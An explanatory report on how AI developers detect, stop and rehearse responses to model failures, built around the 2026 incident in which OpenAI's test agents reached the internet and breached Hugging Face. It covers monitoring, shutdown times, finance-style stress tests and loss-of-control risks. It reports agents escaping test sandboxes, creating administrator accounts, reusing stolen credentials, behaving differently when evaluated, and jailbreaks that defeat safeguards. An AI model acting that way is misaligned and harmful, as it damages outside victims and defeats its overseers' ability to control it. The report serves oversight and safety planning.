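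In August, the requirement covered training by reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. For Astra, it covered all work with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all output from its frontier models in research, 日本時事新聞 reports. If the monitors detect that one of these models has reached the internet, they now page the security team and stop the work without waiting for a person to decide.

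Stopping a model has also become faster. OpenAI's Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It works through the computers that run the models, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The system stores permissions briefly before checking them again, which causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity in July and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the team would have had time to act even if it decided slowly. But the company tested this on an incident it had already studied, after using what it learned to make the monitors better at detecting that kind of behavior, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

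On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise found an unintended way to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The work stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection.

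The monitors performed well in this case, and staff responded much faster than in July. But the stop came long after the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts. The company may not have classed this alert as that serious, so it didn't necessarily break its own rule. The case still suggests that people can take far longer to decide what to do than the technology takes to detect a problem or carry out a shutdown.

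### Calculating the harm

A rough formula shows what these times are worth. If a model does harm at a steady rate, then:

harm = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions an hour. This rate is invented, and in practice it would depend on the model, the task and the number of copies running.

| Case | Total time | Harmful actions at 100 an hour |
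|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's response times, if monitors surface the activity at once | About 1 hour | About 100 |
| The response on 20 September | Under 3 hours | Fewer than 300 |
| The July incident, from internet access on 8 July to containment on 20 July | 12 days | 28,800 |

Shortening the response from twelve days to one hour would reduce the harm by a factor of 288. By the same formula, halving the time allowed for a decision in the one-hour case would prevent 25 of about 100 harmful actions, while cutting the 35-second stop to zero would prevent only one.

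The invented rate is not absurd. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the daily totals in Hugging Face's report add up to 17,613 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. That is between 150 and 190 actions an hour. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed, so the rate of harmful actions was probably lower than the invented one.

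The twelve-day figure also overstates how long the attack on Hugging Face lasted, because the company stopped it on its own after about four days. A victim with weaker security might have remained exposed until OpenAI began containment on 20 July. A developer setting a limit should not count on the victim to stop the harm.

The formula's biggest simplification is that it assumes a constant rate. Most of the agents' attempts achieved nothing, but a single stolen credential could give access to many systems at once. The formula fails altogether for harms that are irreversible or grow on their own. It works best for comparing two responses to the same kind of failure.

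Stopping a model can also take longer than halting its output, because halting it doesn't cancel the credentials it has stolen or remove what it has left on other computers. On 19 July, a different internal model used material from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's services. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. For a harm limit, the time to stop should therefore include the time it takes to remove the model's remaining access, which may end well after the 35 seconds.

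### Harm that the monitors never surface

OpenAI measures its response times from when its monitoring system surfaces a problem. A harm limit would have to count from the first harmful action, because that is when the victim starts to suffer. If the monitors took a day to detect an agent that was causing harm, and staff then met every response-time target, the agent would have been active for 25 hours. At 100 harmful actions an hour, it would have taken 2,500.

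If the monitors never flag the activity, the count toward the impact tolerance never starts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of automated review followed by a human response. The human responders can act only on what the automated layers pass to them, unless someone outside the company notices first. In July, Hugging Face noticed first, and its public disclosure came three days before OpenAI received the alert that led to its investigation.

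A developer could partly close this gap by reconstructing each incident afterward and measuring the full time from the first harmful action. It could also make it easier for victims to report attacks. Hugging Face has changed its system so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. If such a victim could quickly ask the main AI developers whether an attack came from their models, the victim's monitors would help make up for weaknesses in the developers' monitors. On 17 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in contact about the attack, but they needed three more days and a separate investigation to find the connection.

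None of this helps if someone steals a model's weights. The thief can run the model on other computers, where OpenAI has no monitors and Control Room can't stop it. The time to stop would then have no upper bound. A developer could set a meaningful limit only for the theft itself, which it would have to detect and interrupt before the thief had copied the whole model.

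## What could scenario testing add to model evaluations?

A scenario test could show whether an AI developer would notice a dangerous failure and stop it in time. A model evaluation can't show this because it measures the model, not the company running it. For more than a decade, UK regulators have tested how financial firms handle attacks and failures. AI developers have started to let outsiders examine their safeguards, but OpenAI's new programs focus more on models, monitors and defenses than on the people who would have to respond.

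### Testing the model and testing the company

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran these tests at maximum reasoning effort to find the upper limit of the models' abilities. In separate guidance, OpenAI explains that results also depend on the tools and software around a model, and that a useful report specifies which claim the test can support. For example, a hacking test can support the claim that a model can break into a server, but not the claim that someone would notice the break-in and stop it.

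Anthropic's experience shows that a company can test how well its model hacks and still take months to learn that the model has hacked a real organization. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered outside organizations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case from January, which the company did not find until August.

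In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on their experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls. They warn that complex systems can fail when engineers consider only the equipment, or in AI the algorithm, and leave out the people and organizations around it. They want AI safety frameworks to consider both the loss itself and how people could recover before and after a situation escalates.

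Scenario tests can't replace evaluations, though, because a developer can't write a realistic scenario without knowing how quickly its model can find a password or break into a server.

### How finance rehearses a failure

The simplest test is a desk exercise, in which managers talk through an imagined failure. It costs little and can reveal that two people each expect the other to make a decision. But managers can say they would switch to a backup without finding out whether the backup works. In a simulation, they have to respond as events unfold, with incomplete information and little time.

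In CBEST, a UK program that began in 2014, testers imitate the methods of likely attackers and try to break into a firm's live systems (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). The Bank of England and the other regulators publish general lessons for the sector each year. Radmore's *Regulators publish 2023 cyber findings* (2023) lists network security, staff training, incident response and security monitoring among the areas these lessons cover. A single test can therefore show both how an intruder gets in and whether anyone notices. The EU's DORA requires financial firms that regulators select to run similar "threat-led" tests on live systems, normally at least every three years.

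Firms also need to rehearse together because one failure can hit many of them at once. In the UK's sector-wide exercises, including the SIMEX series, firms and authorities respond to the same imagined crisis. An industry group simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider in October 2026, the same month as Google's real outage in London, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

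### The Bank of England's stress tests

In the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test, a hypothetical attacker, helped by a malicious insider, altered payee details at two firms at the same time to redirect payments (scenario and lessons summarized in Financial Institutions News, 2023). The Bank assumed that the disruption had already happened and did not examine the controls that might have prevented or detected it. Firms could adapt the scenario to their own systems as long as they kept it equally severe. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Bank wanted to explore how quickly firms could identify the kind of disruption they faced, and what would happen to financial stability if they missed the impact tolerance.

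Several lessons concerned the links between firms. The Bank advised firms to consider how their decisions would affect others, communicate consistently, and plan another route for payments. A bank that suspends its payments to contain an attack, for example, may leave other banks waiting for money. The test also exposed problems with the Financial Policy Committee's end-of-day deadline, which the committee then revised. So a stress test can reveal problems with a limit itself, as well as a firm's failure to meet it.

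In its voluntary 2024 test, the Bank of England asked firms to model a suspected cyberattack on the settlement of transactions between financial institutions. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* describes three versions: a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. Firms modeled the operational and financial effects of each, and the effects on confidence, according to A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). The suspected attack is especially relevant to AI developers because staff must decide whether to stop something valuable before they know the threat is real, as OpenAI's on-call staff had to on 27 June.

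The participants were good at modeling scenarios and had mature response plans, but they did not fully understand the committee's impact tolerance or how their problems could threaten financial stability. The committee had set that tolerance in 2021, so publishing a limit evidently does not ensure that the people who must meet it understand it.

The European Central Bank made an assumption similar to the UK's when it tested 109 banks in 2024. In its scenario, every preventive measure failed and an attack severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Finextra reports that supervisors found general response and recovery plans in place, with room for improvement.

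The Bank's 2022 test began after the disruption and left out detection, but detection was one of OpenAI's main failures in July. A scenario for an AI developer should therefore begin before anyone has noticed the problem.

The Bank's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* announced that the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test would include a scenario involving frontier AI. According to Business Quarter, the test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank is also updating CBEST and planned a December exercise in which authorities would coordinate their response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents.

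The 2027 test is for financial firms, so it will show how well they cope with an AI-related disruption, not whether a developer could stop its own model. A later exercise could include a developer. A bank under attack would then have to find the right person to call at the developer, which would have to work out whether its models were responsible.

### What AI developers test now

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four outside organizations would work with the company as "embedded assessors":

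- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception.
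- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

External evaluators have mostly tested models before release, from outside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by GovAI, an AI governance research organization, argues that this misses risks that depend on how developers use and govern models internally. GovAI wants continuous assessments that cover the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and whether models behave as intended.

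METR's work comes closest to a scenario test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already worked with METR to stress-test its monitors and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment of them. Such tests can show whether an alert would appear, but they need a second part to show whether people would act on it.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on requests for more access and may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that produced most of the activity in the July break-in.

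OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise, and Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz made the same criticism but still welcomed the program because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors.

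OpenAI is also planning a "security sprint," a period in which its staff and researchers from the security company Cathedral will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defenses. It announced the plan on 2 November without results. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company has also raised its rewards for reporting security flaws, to nearly $172,000 for exceptional cases. The sprint resembles CBEST, and could also test OpenAI's response if the company measured how long its security staff took to notice each attack.

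As for drills, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). This sounds like a desk exercise, and the statement included no response times or results. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi found that executives at AI companies were preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, mainly by trying to educate members of Congress. Such preparation may help a company survive the aftermath of a catastrophe, but it won't help its staff stop one.

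### A scenario from first signal to recovery

The following scenario and its times are hypothetical. The scenario uses the harm limit from the earlier example, which allows one hour of harm, one affected organization and a day for repairs.

A drill could start at 2 a.m. on a public holiday, with a scenario in which a developer is running many copies of a new model in a hacking test. Someone has misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. An agent finds the connection and, ten minutes later, uses a stolen password to enter another company's server. The organizers built that server as a decoy, and a prewritten program stands in for the agent, so the drill doesn't endanger a real outsider. The on-call staff don't know that it is a drill, but the organizers can end it at any time.

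The organizers also inject failures, meaning that they deliberately break things the staff would expect to rely on. They count the minutes from when the agent reaches the internet:

| Stage | Injected failure | The developer passes if |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | The main monitor has stopped working without warning | Another monitor raises an alert by minute 20 |
| Alert | The first person on call doesn't answer | Someone with authority to stop the test has the alert by minute 25 |
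| Decision | A researcher says that strange behavior is normal in a hacking test | Staff order a stop by minute 40, unless they can show that the alert is false |
| Stop | One copy is missing from the record of running models | Every copy has stopped by minute 45 |
| Cleanup | The agent has created an extra administrator account | Staff have removed all its access and warned the other company by minute 60 |
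| Recovery | The record of the agent's actions is incomplete | The other company's server is safe and working again within a day |
| Restart | Managers want to resume the test the next morning | The test stays off until staff know how the agent got out |

Several of these failures, such as the overlooked copy and the extra administrator account, resemble what happened at OpenAI in 2026, so a scenario that combines them is severe but plausible.

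Even a desk exercise would show that a developer with OpenAI's response times could use up the hour before stopping the agent or removing its access. Staff could take the full 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 to check it.

Suppose the developer does better in the drill. The alert comes at minute 12 and reaches someone with authority at minute 17. The order to stop comes at minute 29, the last copy stops at minute 34, and staff finish removing the agent's access at minute 49. They needed 37 minutes after the alert, so they could have met the one-hour limit even if the alert had come as late as minute 23.

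The organizers then make the scenario harder until the developer exceeds its limit. In their script, the agent enters a second company at minute 50 if it is still running:

| Version | Alert | Last copy stops | Access removed | Companies entered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | Minute 12 | Minute 34 | Minute 49 | 1 | Within the limit |
| Backup monitor fails too, and a routine check finds the agent | Minute 25 | Minute 47 | Minute 62 | 1 | Two minutes too slow |
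| Agent works twice as fast | Minute 12 | Minute 34 | Minute 49 | 2 | One company too many |

In the last version, staff respond as quickly as in the first run, but the agent reaches the second company at minute 25, nine minutes before the last copy stops. A developer could use this to connect its evaluations with its drills. If an evaluation showed that a new model worked twice as fast as the old one, the developer would know it had to improve its response before using the model in such tests.

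### When the model or the staff recognize a test

A model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of being evaluated affected their behavior. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

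A scenario test can partly avoid the problem because it tests the developer's response. A program or a person can play the misbehaving model. But a prewritten program can't improvise, so staff may learn to catch a model that is more predictable than a real one.

Staff can recognize a test too. If they know a drill is coming, they will keep their phones close and answer quickly, and the results will be better than they would be in a real incident. Surprise drills are more realistic but interrupt real work, and after enough of them, someone may dismiss a real alert as another drill. A developer can reduce this danger by requiring staff to treat every alert as real until the organizers end the exercise.

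### Tests that do real damage

The Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four incidents all began in tests. One outside partner had built all four of Anthropic's tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is standard in hacking tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other incidents as serious.

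Better isolation would not have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorized actions.

Developers should be careful about copying CBEST's attacks on live systems, because a test using a capable model without safeguards would often fail the PRA's condition that live tests carry no material risk of real disruption. A developer can avoid most of the danger by using decoy targets and a scripted agent. It can still test the real alerts, on-call staff and shutdown system, for example by having them stop a small, harmless job.

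### Failures that nobody rehearsed

A company can pass every drill and still be unprepared for the failure that occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern aircraft accidents to flawed safety requirements, where engineers missed or misjudged a hazard. They say none has come from a failure to check that a system met its requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 crashes in which designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. An AI developer that tests itself against poorly chosen scenarios could also miss or misjudge a hazard.

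Outsiders can help by writing some of the scenarios, and organizers can vary how the agent gets out and what else goes wrong. Much of the response is also the same whether the agent escaped through a misconfigured network or a flaw that nobody knew about. Someone has to receive the alert, find and switch off every running copy, and warn the victims.

Detection depends much more on the cause. A monitor that reliably catches agents connecting to the internet may miss an agent that slips harmful code into an ordinary software update. So success in drills is better evidence that staff will act quickly on an alert than that they will get one.

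## For which AI risks can the harm be limited after a failure?

A developer can usually limit the harm from a service outage, and often the harm from someone misusing a model it hosts or from its own agents acting without permission. It has much less chance once someone else has the model's weights or knows enough to make a biological weapon, and none once people have permanently lost control of an AI system. These cases differ in whether anyone still has the time and means to act after a safeguard fails.

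### Four conditions for limiting harm

UK regulators can ask a bank to recover within two hours because an ordinary outage leaves the bank able to do something about it. Their rules don't list what makes this possible, but they seem to rely on four conditions:

- Someone notices the failure before the harm reaches the limit.
- Someone can stop the failure faster than the harm grows.
- People can repair the damage done in the meantime.
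- The backup does not fail along with the main safeguard.

When a bank's payments stop, customers complain within minutes, the harm builds up over hours, and the bank can usually correct their accounts afterward. The bank's map of its payment service should show whether the backup depends on the same system as the main service.

A developer can't make up for missing one condition by doing very well on another. OpenAI's ability to stop a model in 35 seconds doesn't limit the harm if nobody knows that the model needs stopping. Being able to repair the damage can partly make up for a slow response, though. If people can repair the damage fully, a slow response only adds to costs, but if they can't repair it at all, the response has to come before the damage begins.

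The condition about backups is easy to overlook because two safeguards look safer than one. In OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of a set of difficult requests for hacking help. Suppose a separate monitor also misses 8.5% of them. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, about 7 requests in 1,000 get past both. If the monitor misses the same requests that the model fails to refuse, 85 in 1,000 get past both, and the monitor adds no protection.

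Attackers push the result toward the worse figure because they look for tricks that defeat all the safeguards at once. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer that multiplies its safeguards' failure rates together will probably underestimate the chance that they all fail.

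### Why doubling defeats a fixed response time

Multiplying a rate of harm by a response time works only if the rate stays the same. Some harms feed on themselves. An agent that has taken over one computer may use it to take over the next, and an infected person infects others. If the harm doubles at regular intervals, then:

harm after time t = starting harm × 2^(t ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a developer sets a limit of 100 compromised outside computers. A failure begins with one computer, and staff always take two hours to stop it. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the doubling time:

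| Doubling time | Computers compromised after two hours | Time until the failure reaches 100 computers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 4 | About 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 64 | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 4,096 | About 1 hour 6 minutes |

The same staff with the same plan finish well within the limit, just within it, or at about 41 times the limit, depending on how fast the failure is. The developer would learn almost nothing about the fast failure from a drill on the slow one.

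Doubling also makes a faster response much more useful than a higher limit. In the fastest case, cutting the response from two hours to one reduces the damage from 4,096 computers to 64. With a steady rate of harm, the same improvement would only halve the damage. Raising the limit from 100 computers to 200 gives staff only ten more minutes.

Real failures don't grow this smoothly. An intruder may run out of easy targets, or find one password that opens a hundred computers at once. A developer can still use the formula to check whether its response time is anywhere near short enough:

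time available = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ starting harm)

It would need to repeat the check for each new model. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI later found that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, significantly outperformed that trend. Task length measures ability rather than damage, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long won't necessarily break into computers twice as fast. But a response time that was adequate for last year's models may now be too slow.

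Harm that doubles slowly can be just as dangerous if the response is even slower. A disease outbreak that doubled every three days would spread far more slowly than the agent in the table, but it would still grow about a thousandfold in a month, and health authorities would have no way to stop it within two hours.

### Six hazards compared

The table applies the four conditions to six hazards. The entries are judgments, not measurements.

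| Hazard | Noticed in time? | Stopped fast enough? | Repairable? | Independent backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Yes, users complain at once | Usually | Mostly, unless lives depended on the service | Yes, if it doesn't share a supplier with the main service |
| Cyber misuse of a hosted model | Often, though attacks can resemble defensive work | The developer can cut off the user but can't recall finished attack code | Often, but stolen data stays stolen | Partly, since victims have their own defenses |
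| Unauthorized acts by internal agents | Only if monitors cover the work | Yes, while the agents run on the developer's computers | Often | Doubtful if agents can reach the monitors |
| Stolen or openly released weights | A release, yes. A theft, perhaps not | No | Nobody can recall the copies, though victims can repair some of the harm | Only outside the developer |
| Help with biological weapons | Perhaps, before an attack | Possibly before an attack, very hard after one | No, if people die | Partly, through police and health authorities |
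| Lasting loss of control over an AI system | Perhaps too late | No, by definition | No | Unlikely if AI systems supervise one another |

Of the AI risks, a service outage is the closest to what the financial rules were built for. Restoring the service usually limits the harm, and the main exception is when a customer can't wait. If a hospital used a model for urgent decisions, restoring it the next day would not help patients who needed it overnight. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends redundancy for such critical services and gives hospitals' backup power as an example. The equivalent for an AI model would be a way for doctors to work without it. A second AI provider would be a poor backup if both providers rented computers in the same data center.

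According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that hosts its model and controls access to it can detect and disrupt misuse, improve its safeguards as weaknesses emerge, block users and withdraw the model. These measures don't affect what a user has already obtained from the model. Arghire (2026), in *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, reported that attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and develop code, the day after it became public. The flaw let them read any file on the server without logging in. If a model had supplied their attack code, banning its user two days later would not have stopped the attack.

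However, a working attack usually takes more than one step, which favors the defender. In a test described in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who opened it. A criminal would still have to bring people to the site, and someone might notice the site, the thefts or the Firefox flaw before many had visited.

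Developers have the best chance of stopping agents quickly when the agents are internal, because they run on the developer's own computers. In July, OpenAI had trouble noticing the attack on Hugging Face, which ended it without OpenAI's help. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier version of the Chinese model, to help defend itself. GLM-5.2 is a good example of an independent backup, since OpenAI's mistakes could not switch it off. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but a critic quoted in the same article called this overstated. Hugging Face is an AI company with unusual expertise, and a school or a small hospital attacked by the same agents might not have coped.

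### When someone else has the weights

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses every option on AISI's list. If the model has dangerous abilities, AISI says the result is "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." A cloud company that runs a copy can still monitor its own customers, but anyone can avoid that monitoring by running the model privately.

The safeguards inside the model offer little protection either. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, sometimes refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Anyone with the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. All the developer's safeguards therefore fail together, and any backup has to come from someone else.

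A developer that releases a model's weights can act to limit harm only before the release, because it cannot change the copies that people have downloaded. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that this ability "developed faster than we expected." Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen its controls.

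An irreversible release doesn't necessarily lead to irreversible damage. In early fall 2026, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical security flaws then followed, which some people called "Black October." At the end of the month, Lambert still largely defended the argument, but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive, hurried repairs.

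So far this looks like disruption rather than collapse. Emergency teams are under strain, but companies are finding and fixing the flaws. However, this evidence covers only a couple of months, one model and one kind of harm. Damaged software can be rewritten, so even a release that can't be reversed might cause mostly temporary damage. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model that helps someone start an epidemic.

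### Biological weapons and lasting loss of control

According to AISI, by December 2025 models were outperforming PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols, and working out why an experiment had failed. Safeguards vary between models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in tests that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison.

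Someone who gets dangerous advice still has to build the weapon, so the developer of a hosted model may have months to notice the conversation and warn the authorities. If the person runs an open-weight model at home, nobody else sees the conversation. After someone releases a contagious pathogen, none of the four conditions reliably holds. People notice the release only when patients fall ill, after the disease has spread, and deaths can't be reversed. OpenAI had harms like this in mind when it made "irremediable" outcomes a reason to track a risk.

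A developer would therefore have to set its harm limit at an earlier event. For example, it could require its monitors to cut off a user before they receive complete instructions for any step in making a weapon. Even this limit would be unreliable, because the user cannot unlearn the part that got through and nobody knows how much advice is enough. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on that question gave ambiguous results.

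Setting a limit is even harder for loss of control, partly because it might have no clear beginning. Bernardi and colleagues describe a gradual version in which companies, governments and armies give more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem more efficient. Eventually, humans no longer make the important decisions or have any effective way to oversee them. This could happen without anyone intending harm, and a developer would have no clear point from which to time a response.

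The backup could weaken at the same pace. Institutions may rely on AI auditors as the work of AI systems becomes too complicated for people to check. An auditor that shares the flaws of the systems it checks would approve their mistakes. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies undo corporate decisions that hurt consumers. This would work only while the agencies still had that power. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some risks may cause permanent damage if they go unchecked even temporarily.

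The earlier stages are easier to manage. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to make itself more capable. This would be alarming but not irreversible. Mengesha finds that current safety frameworks have no explicit triggers or response plans for such a case. A plan could settle beforehand who searches for the copies, which cloud companies to call, and who has the authority to cut off the copies' computing power.

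### Objections and replies

Someone could object that the assume-failure approach handles outages well but does almost nothing about epidemics and similar disasters, which are the reason safety frameworks exist. Mengesha wants much more preparation for failure but still accepts that prevention comes first for existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival.

A developer can assume that one safeguard has failed without assuming that the disaster has happened, and then test whether the other safeguards would contain the problem. For biological weapons, it might suppose that a user has got past the model's refusals and test whether the monitors catch the conversation. In another test, it could switch off the monitors and see whether a second set of filters still blocks the answer.

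This reply depends on knowing which safeguards fail together. If one jailbreak defeats both the refusals and the monitors, the developer should count them as a single safeguard and assume that both have failed. If no other safeguard remains, that would be a good reason not to release the model, and checking each safeguard separately might not have revealed it.

For some harms, a developer could also set the limit at zero. It might tolerate no theft of a complete set of weights and no complete instructions for a weapon. A zero limit resembles prevention because it leaves no time to respond once the event has occurred, and no one can guarantee that it will be met. However, stealing the weights of a large model involves several steps, such as getting into the network, finding the files and copying them out. The developer can assume that a thief has completed the first step and test whether staff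 would stop the rest. A zero limit also removes any argument about whether a small breach is serious enough to report.

Outsiders also bear much of the harm. People choose their bank, and it can usually compensate them, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking tests, and nobody would choose to be exposed to an engineered virus. A developer that sets its own limit is deciding how much damage strangers should tolerate. It could at least measure the harm from the victims' side, as the FCA does when it asks what a firm's clients could not easily recover from. That would only partly solve the problem if the developer still did the measuring.

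A limit might also lead managers to treat any harm below it as acceptable. If they accept one affected company per failure, they may disregard harm to the first company. Keeping capability thresholds and counting minor incidents would reduce this danger, since a developer would still have to explain why small failures kept happening. Companies without a limit also accept harm. When OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite the June alert, the company was already tolerating some risk to outsiders without having decided how much to tolerate.

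The UK rules require banks to stay within tolerance only in "plausible" scenarios, which excuses them in the most extreme ones, such as losing the power supply. For an AI developer, the excused scenarios could be the ones that led people to write safety frameworks in the first place. A company could call an engineered epidemic too extreme, leave it out of its tests and pass all of them. There are no past cases that anyone could use to prove the company wrong.

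The best way around this is to ask whether a safeguard could plausibly fail, rather than whether the disaster is plausible. Filters fail regularly, as Far.ai's hundreds of jailbreaks show. The developer can start from such a failure and trace where it might lead, even if the outcome is extreme. It could also copy the PRA's practice of testing some scenarios in which a firm expects to fail. If a developer can't contain a hazard in such a test, it learns that prevention is its only protection against that hazard, and it can set stricter capability thresholds.

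### Protection outside the developer

Measures other than a developer's own safeguards can also limit harm. Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps: an ability is developed, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Most AI safety work acts on the first two steps, by changing the model or restricting who can use it. The paper calls for more "adaptation," meaning measures that reduce the damage from an ability that has already spread.

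Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The company can adapt in three ways:

- It can avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- It can defend itself by training staff to spot the emails and letting very few people open the most sensitive files.
- It can plan a remedy, such as storing false documents among the real ones so that the stolen files are less useful.

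The case for adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of training AI models. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As training gets cheaper, restrictions at a few leading companies cover a smaller share of the models that could do harm. The paper compares this to climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also build defenses against the warming that happens anyway.

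Adaptation by other organizations can supply conditions for limiting harm that a developer can't meet alone. A company that detects intruders quickly may notice an attack that the developer's monitors missed. Well-maintained software slows an intruder down, and spare equipment makes the damage easier to repair. These measures are also less likely to fail along with the developer's safeguards, because different people run them. They matter most for open-weight models, because the developer can do little once the weights are released.

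Mengesha goes further, arguing that even 99% reliable prevention would let some failures through in a system as complicated as the AI industry and its users. If governments and companies can't coordinate a response to those failures or learn from them, they have to rely even more on prevention, which then looks like the only strategy because nobody has built another. This doesn't make prevention less valuable, but the next dollar may do more good if spent on preparing to respond.

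The neglect has an economic explanation. A company that slows its work or keeps emergency capacity on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. In experiments Mengesha cites, groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger point lay, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI developers face similar uncertainty because they disagree about which abilities are dangerous and don't know how the others would respond. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for the same set of scenarios before any of them happened.

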